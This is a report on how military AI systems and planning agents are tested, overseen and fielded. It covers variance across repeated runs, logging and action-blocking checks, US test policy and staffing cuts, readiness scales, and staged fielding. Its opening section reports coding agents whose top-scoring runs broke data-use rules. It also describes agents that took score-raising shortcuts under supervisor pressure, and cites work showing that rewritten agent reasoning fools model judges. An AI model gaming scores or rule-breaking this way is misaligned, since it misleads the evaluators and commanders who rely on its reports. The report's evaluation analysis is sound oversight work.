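An agent with a steady average score can still be inconsistent on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. Its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Consistency may also depend on the type of task. In the repeated runs of *Automating ML for Science* (2026), gains that depended on a new insight varied more than gains from routine engineering, which were fairly stable. Drawing up a campaign plan probably involves both kinds of work, so a consistent record on office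 software is weak evidence that an agent will plan consistently.

Comparing agents takes many runs when their results vary widely between identical runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more among identical runs than average results varied among the combinations. Comparing three runs of each would have put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

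Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so an evaluator who chose the top score would have chosen a run that broke the rules. The agents' gains also shrank by two thirds on flights from a later year.

Some evidence suggests that agents also behave differently depending on how people supervise them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a user watched only an agent's public test score and kept pressing for a higher one. Under more pressure, agents sooner began using shortcuts that raised the score without improving the real result. Explicitly telling them not to use the public answers mostly stopped this. No one appears to have published a similar experiment with a military staff, but a commander who judges an agent by how many plans it produces could apply the same kind of pressure.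 Testers could vary what the supervisor asks for and see whether the agent begins to skip checks.

### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues find no public basis for a broad claim such as "this planning agent is reliable". They think four narrower kinds of claim could be supported if the methods mature.

Testers might evaluate the claim that an agent works within a bounded mission, such as drafting supply plans for one brigade, in one region, from a fixed list of databases. They would sample scenarios from the full range of conditions within these limits. The limits are similar to a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive, but they are harder to set because an enemy tries to create conditions outside them.

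To judge whether an agent's whole sequence of steps is acceptable, testers need a log of every source, tool and message, along with rules about what must happen and in what order. The final answer isn't enough, because an agent that deletes the right server without checking its permissions has completed the task but may delete the wrong server next time. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents that manage cloud computing services in three scenarios. The tasks were complete by ordinary measures, but the logs showed substantial failures, particularly in how the agents used tools and retrieved information from memory.

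Testers often have a language model judge these logs, as they do with written briefs. The review cites research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using model judges to find runs that need closer review, but not to certify an agent.

A separate program can check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect and block any that breaks a rule, such as sending an order that no officer has approved. Testers can try many forbidden actions and confirm that the program stops them, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it will. This works only for precise rules, because no program can reliably check one like "follow the commander's intent". It also doesn't test whether a plan that follows the rules would win the battle.

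**The agent's variation stays within measured limits.** Testers run the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the steps and results differ. A later change that exceeds this spread is a sign of drift. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes five runs per task, excluding those in which the test equipment failed. Five runs are enough to expose an agent like B, but an agent that fails a tenth of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing all five. For a fielding decision, testers should also report the equipment failures separately, because a lost connection in the field would also leave the staff without a plan.

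Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more repeats of each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyzes how this choice affects the conclusions. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 70 percent, its rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, and testers can do 100 runs. Running 100 tasks once each estimates the average with a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 8 points for running 20 tasks five times each. However, running each task only once can't show which tasks the agent does erratically.

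### New methods, or established practice applied continuously

One answer to the review is that militaries already know how to manage people who choose their sources, remember past work and disagree about plans. They start them on limited tasks, check the results and gradually extend their authority. Army Cyber Command is treating its agents similarly. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents where necessary and decide which tasks they may eventually do alone. For now, a person remains involved in all of the work.

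The review's evidence is too limited to rule out this view. Richard and colleagues used public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found their interviewees through personal contacts. They acknowledge that classified programmes and informal practice, including continuous security authorization and frequent software testing, may already meet some of the needs they identify. They also inferred the weaknesses of established methods from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not test an agent to see whether those methods fail. Many of the newer methods they discuss are also untried in military headquarters.

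Many of the recommended methods also extend older engineering. Testers have long injected faults into systems and blocked forbidden actions. The flight-delay experiment used repeated runs, hidden test data and an audit of the results, all standard techniques, and these exposed unstable and rule-breaking agents. To handle variation between runs, testers therefore need larger samples more than new statistical methods.

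An agent's memory is a stronger reason to change the methods. Repeating a test every week adds little if the tested agent starts each time with an empty memory while the agent in the field has accumulated six weeks of conclusions. Testers need to copy the fielded agent's current memory into the test and record where each entry came from, so that they can trace a bad plan back to its source. They also have to retest the whole system when it starts delegating to a new subagent, even if that subagent has passed its own tests.

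Daily checks also depend on people noticing errors in time. They suit work whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse, such as sorting security alerts. A flawed campaign plan may look sound until units have moved, and a mistaken strike can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their argument is reasonable if the person using the assistant catches most of its failures. Agent Network relies on commanders to make every decision, so testers would have to measure how many of its failures commanders catch.

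An experiment could show how much the methods need to change for a particular agent. The review suggests keeping a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, and periodically giving that copy and the version in service some of the same problems. If their results differ no more than repeated runs of the frozen copy do, the original test results are probably still a fair guide to how the agent handles those problems. If they differ much more, testing the frozen copy more often won't help, and testers will have to evaluate the agent with the memory it has built up.

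## How results inform decisions to field a system

The people who test a military system usually report their results to an official who decides whether units receive it. That official is also responsible for the budget, the schedule and commanders' requests. A good test can therefore have no effect on the decision if the report arrives late, leaves out what the official needs to know, or goes to an official who has already promised the system to a commander.

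### Who decides and what they can choose

In the United States, an acquisition official in one of the services usually decides whether to field a system. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive officers who had managed most weapons programmes, Military Times reports.

Congress requires the largest programmes to complete independent operational testing before they go beyond their first small production run. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, must also have told the defense secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable. DOT&E approves the test plans beforehand but can't veto fielding. An official can go ahead after an unfavorable report, though Congress will have a copy of it.

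Many AI-enabled systems are fielded through faster routes that require fewer reports. When personnel build an agent with Agent Designer and share it with their team, they in effect decide to field it.

An official who does receive a test report has four main choices. For the invented tank aid that finds vehicles well in the open but poorly under camouflage nets, they might look like this:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
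|---|---|---|
| Field | Crews do better with the aid even in the worst conditions they are likely to meet | Any fault the testers missed reaches every unit |
| Field with limits | The aid helps in some conditions, and crews can keep to those | Crews may ignore the limits under pressure |
| Fix and retest | Engineers know why the aid misses netted vehicles and can collect images of them | Units wait, and the fix may cause new errors |
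| Stop | The aid makes crews worse and a fix would cost more than it is worth | Units keep their present equipment |

The Army has a formal version of the second choice, called conditional release. Units get equipment that doesn't yet meet every requirement, along with restrictions and a plan for lifting them.

A limit on a system's use helps only if the crew can follow it. Telling crews not to rely on the aid against netted vehicles would achieve little, because they don't know a netted vehicle is there until they find it. They could follow an order to search the sector themselves before looking at the aid's marks, but this would lose much of the time the aid saves.

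To help an official choose limits on a system's use, the report has to give the results for each condition, the conditions nobody tested, and the share of the software's errors that crews caught. A verdict of "effective" or "not effective" isn't enough. Crews need much of the same detail. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that people can exercise meaningful control over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which takes rigorous testing as well as training.

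### Readiness scales

Officials often want a single number for how ready a system is. The usual one is the technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment. At level 7, they have demonstrated it in an operational environment. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real missions.

The scale measures how far a system's development has progressed, not how well the system performs. Patriot would have rated a 9 after the 1991 Gulf War, but it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

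A companion scale of human readiness levels, which became a US standard in 2021, also runs from 1 to 9 and rates how ready a system is for the people who will use it. An official should use the lower of the two ratings, not the average, because a mature technology doesn't make up for an interface that crews misread. Both ratings apply to a particular version of a system, so a vehicle that gets a new AI model should be rated again on both scales.

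### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires higher-level approval for some autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve them at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

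Before development, the reviewers check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that there is a plan for testing. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has performed as intended in realistic tests and that operators have suitable training and procedures. Lawyers must also have reviewed the weapon. The directive sets no pass mark, so the reviewers have to judge how much testing is enough. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

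The review doesn't apply to most systems that people operate jointly with software. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons such as ATLAS, and autonomous weapons that an operator supervises while they defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption, despite its record in 2003. The review also doesn't cover Maven, because Maven is not a weapon.

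The directive may soon change because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires an update. The update is meant to account for AI's new capabilities, and the memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) explains that one of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", meaning that systems should be reliable, robust and controllable. The deadline for the update passed on September 3, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 review still seems to be in force. The Pentagon has to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may learn of a revision before the public does.

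### What another test is worth

Suppose that, compared with keeping the present equipment, a system is worth 10 points if it works and costs 30 if it fails. If there is a 70 percent chance that it works, fielding it now is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

If a system has a 70 percent chance of working, and fielding it scores 10 points if it works and −30 if it fails, the expected score is −2. Without more information, it is better to keep the present equipment, which scores 0. A perfect test would let officials field the system only if it works, which raises the expected score to 0.7 × 10 = 7 points before any deduction for delay. If the chance that the system works is 90 percent, the expected score is 6 without a test and 9 with a perfect one, so the test adds only 3.

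| Chance that the system works | Field now | Perfect test first | Added by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| 75% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |

The last column compares the test with the better of fielding now and not fielding at all. The test is worth most at 75 percent, where those two choices are equally good.

Real tests make errors, which reduces their value. A test that catches 80 percent of failing systems and wrongly rejects 10 percent of working ones adds 4.5 points when the system has a 70 percent chance of working, compared with 7 for a perfect test. When that chance is 90 percent, the imperfect test adds 1.5 points, compared with 3 for a perfect one.

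The case for speed is that delay also harms troops. Hegseth said in his November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If the system's 10 points build up evenly over 20 months, after which the enemy finds a countermeasure, each month of testing takes half a point from the value of a working system. At 90 percent, a perfect test is then worth doing only if it takes less than about seven months. Military programmes often take far longer than that. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) cites an average of about 12 years for 79 major programmes to deliver their first capability.

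The argument for more testing is that nobody knows the 90 percent figure in advance. Confidence in a system comes largely from earlier tests, and a developer's own estimate is likely to be too high. If the true figure is 70 percent, a perfect test is worth doing even if it takes a year. People may also blame testing too much for delays. GAO found that programmes often start with unrealistic plans and that testing frequently just reveals the problem. Skipping the test would leave the fault for the troops to find.

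How much testing is needed before fielding depends largely on the harm a failure would do. If a failed reconnaissance drone loses 2 points instead of 30, fielding it with a 70 percent chance that it works is worth 6.4 points, and a perfect test would add only 0.6. It would be sensible to hand such drones out and see which ones work. A failure in an aid that proposes targets can kill the people the military is trying to protect, so fielding one as quickly is much harder to justify.

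### The 2026 AI strategy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 calls for speed across the department. It directs officials to arrange with AI companies for the military to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can remove.

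The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes. But the Pentagon's test manual for AI and its principles for responsible AI are only department policy, so the board could in principle waive much of the AI-specific requirements. In his January speech, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as data sharing and testing are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. KJZZ quotes him arguing in the same speech that moving too slowly endangers national security more than "imperfect alignment" does.

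Thirty days is very little time to test a planning aid with real staffs. The controlled trial of 16 crews described earlier needs 32 sessions. At two sessions a day, the trial would take 16 of the roughly 22 working days, leaving about six to install the model, check its security and analyze the results. Every new model would need a new trial, because crews who have learned one model's typical mistakes may not notice the next one's.

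There is a good case for replacing models quickly in many uses, because an outdated model also makes mistakes and a new one may fix faults that users already know about. Quick replacement is probably right for drafting routine documents. For targeting, the new model could run alongside the old one for a few weeks, hidden from operators, while testers compare the two models' output. This would meet the spirit of the 30-day target without letting an untested model influence a strike.

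Reporting requirements may matter as much as the waivers. The strategy calls for metrics on how new AI capabilities affect the mission, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. It also requires monthly figures on how fast the department's priority projects deploy AI, as Holland & Knight notes. Officials who have to show progress every month will find it easier to improve deployment speed, which is easy to measure, than the effect on the mission, which may take a long trial to detect.

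### The test office after the cuts

In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any functions the law didn't require and to cut its staff. Military Times reports that the memo reduced the office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. From January to June 2026, the auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which provides DOT&E with analysts and stores its test data. Their staffing table starts from a lower figure, perhaps because it counts different posts:

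| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office has recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment is almost back to its former size, but the land warfare section, which would normally assess a system such as an AI aid for tanks, has about a quarter of its earlier posts. The reorganization also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

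The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain all of this, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The list fell by about a third but civilian posts fell by half, so each remaining post covers more programmes. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown. GAO reports that a stoppage on the support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

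This is good evidence that the office can check less than before, but it doesn't show that the office has missed a faulty system, and the audit identified no such case. The warnings about risk come from staff who lost colleagues and took on more work. They know the job best, but they also have a reason to emphasize the damage.

Faster acquisition routes make the staffing problem worse. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires for major programmes. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should put oversight of the middle tier into law.

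Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. In September 2026 Reed and two other Democratic senators wrote that the Pentagon seemed to be putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, also raised concerns about oversight, complaining at a hearing in 2025 that the department often has too little clarity about who is responsible for what.

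### Audits of test policy and of ten AI projects

For the 2025 GAO audit, which ran from August 2023 to December 2025, auditors compared the written test policies of the Pentagon and the services with practices they had found at leading companies. These practices include bringing in testers early, testing in repeated short cycles, using digital models of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. The auditors also read documents from eight weapons programmes and visited three test organizations.

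Policies for software and urgent needs contained some of these practices, but policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

The audit focused on binding policy for weapons in general, not on optional guidance, so it doesn't show how well anyone tests AI. Practice can also differ from policy, since a programme can involve testers early without being told to or ignore a policy that tells it to. The commercial standard is also incomplete, since few companies sell products that an enemy is trying to defeat. Still, the recommendations support part of the case for speed, because testing early and often should find faults while they are cheap to fix.

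The audit of October 2026 comes closest to the systems that commanders now receive. GAO asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each, including target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers included the following:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
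|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do any requirements match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The tenets are six broad commitments from a 2021 memo, on matters such as governance and testing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the department has signaled that its staff should carry them out, though they are not formal rules.

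Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Either obstacle could keep a tester from finding out why a model fails.

Central support was also limited. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026, the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but it had done neither by October 22.

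### What surveys of officials can show

A survey like this can show that a gap exists. An official has little reason to pretend not to know whether anyone will monitor a system, so the three "don't know" answers are believable. A simple remedy is to name the person responsible for monitoring before fielding the system.

The survey can't show how common the gap is. GAO warns that the ten cases don't represent the whole department. Even if the sample were random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of all projects. That is roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

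The answers also describe what officials know or intend, not how the systems perform. The seven who expected monitoring could not yet say whether it would detect problems. The four whose offices had identified no operational risks may have safe projects or may not have looked for risks. An official deciding whether to field a system would learn more from reading its risk analysis than from knowing that one exists.

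The survey also closed five months before the AI strategy appeared, so it can't show whether the pressure for speed has changed how these teams work. GAO could repeat the questions for the same ten projects and ask for documents to support each answer. The results still wouldn't represent the whole department, but they would show whether these projects had improved.

### Project Agincourt

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. The project is meant to bring operators, engineers and companies together in short development cycles. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will help determine which systems the military should expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

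In an October 19 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They promised that nobody will declare a system ready "on paper" and that commanders must be able to use it in combat. The letter gives no date for operational testing to begin. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines in an internal memo.

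The plan has several advantages. A competition compares systems under the same conditions, which a company's own demonstration doesn't. Commanders in Europe and the Pacific can choose different equipment, which is useful because a drone can do well in one place and badly in another. And a drone maker that hears from its users every week can respond to new jamming before a formal test programme would have finished its test plan.

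A short competition can pick the wrong winner. Suppose one drone hits its target on 60 percent of flights and another on 50 percent, and each flies 20 times. The worse drone will match or beat the better one nearly a third of the time. If the organizers then drop the better drone, they will never collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. They could instead keep small numbers of each close competitor until more flights show which is better.

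Combat provides more flights to evaluate, but under unequal conditions, and a drone's hit rate depends on which launches the organizers count. They would need to define failure beforehand. Otherwise, although the plan promises a decision based on evidence, that decision would depend on which results reach the people in charge.

Testing may also be less independent when the organization that runs it is responsible for fielding the system. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar robotics command with its own authority over operational tests. Troops who will depend on a drone have a strong reason to test it honestly, but their commanders may also have publicly committed to fielding it quickly. DOT&E could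 provide an outside check by approving the test plans and publishing its own judgement, if it had enough staff.

### Fielding in stages

Officials can give a system to a few units before all testing is finished, then expand its use if the results are good.

The system in the earlier example has a 70 percent chance of working. Giving it to a tenth of the units loses 0.2 points on average, a tenth of the loss from fielding it everywhere. If that trial reveals whether the system works, the other units adopt it only if it does, which adds an average of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points. The total is 6.1 points, almost as much as with a perfect test, and some troops get the system immediately.

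The trial has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a failing system goes wrong once in 1,000 uses and the first units use it 300 times, they have a 74 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Officials who then expand the system gain about 0.1 points on average instead of 6.1. Staged fielding therefore tends to catch frequent problems, such as a confusing display, but miss rare disasters, such as marking a friendly vehicle as an enemy.

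Limiting the first stage to uses in which errors do little harm can turn an average loss into a gain. Fielding fewer copies of the system can't do this by itself, because it reduces the gains and losses in the same proportion. Suppose a limited version would gain 4 points if it worked and lose 4 if it failed. With a 70 percent chance of working, fielding it would be worth 1.6 points on average, even if nobody learned anything from it.

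Each stage needs a written condition for moving to the next, such as a minimum number of uses in woodland or at night. Someone other than the programme's manager should confirm that the unit has met it. Without such a condition, a trial tends to grow just because other units ask to join.

### Monitoring for drift

A system that passed its tests can become less reliable after fielding because of drift, which is a change over time in its inputs or behavior that makes earlier test results less informative. For example, the enemy may buy different vehicles, a sensor lens may wear, or an agent's memory may accumulate mistaken conclusions.

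Monitoring needs a limit that distinguishes drift from chance variation. Suppose 80 percent of an aid's alerts were correct in testing, and crews check 200 alerts a week. They should find about 160 correct. If the true share were still 80 percent, the weekly count would fall below 144 less than once in five years, so a count below 144 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true share dropped to 70 percent, the first week's count would have about a 70 percent chance of triggering one.

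The trigger can be met even if the software hasn't deteriorated, because the share of correct alerts also falls when real targets become rarer. Problems can go unnoticed while the count stays steady, because crews who have come to trust the aid may mark wrong alerts as correct, and missed vehicles don't appear in the count or in combat logs. Someone outside the unit should therefore re-examine a random sample of the imagery each month, including images without alerts.

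### Retesting and withdrawal

Some changes should prompt a retest even if performance hasn't dropped. After any change to a weapon that has completed operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that its critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures can also require a new senior review. The same list would suit decision aids if it also included new data sources and changes in the staff who check the output.

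A change in the operator's role also belongs on the list, because test results apply only to the mode of use tested. Such changes may be coming. According to Bloomberg, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

How much to retest depends on the change. A new map color needs little more than a check that users can read it, while a new AI model requires repeating the original image tests and the crew trial. Keeping the old version installed lets the unit switch back if the new one does worse.

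Somebody also needs the authority to switch a system off, and should know in advance what would justify doing so. During the Scarlet Dragon exercises, operators turned off algorithms that had become less accurate. This is easy for a crew that still has practice in the manual procedure, but may not be an option for a headquarters that has cut its targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 because the software does the rest of the work. Without the software, the headquarters could not do most of that work, so its commander would have a strong reason to keep a failing system running. The Army could measure this problem by switching Maven off halfway through an exercise and counting how many targets the remaining staff can still check.
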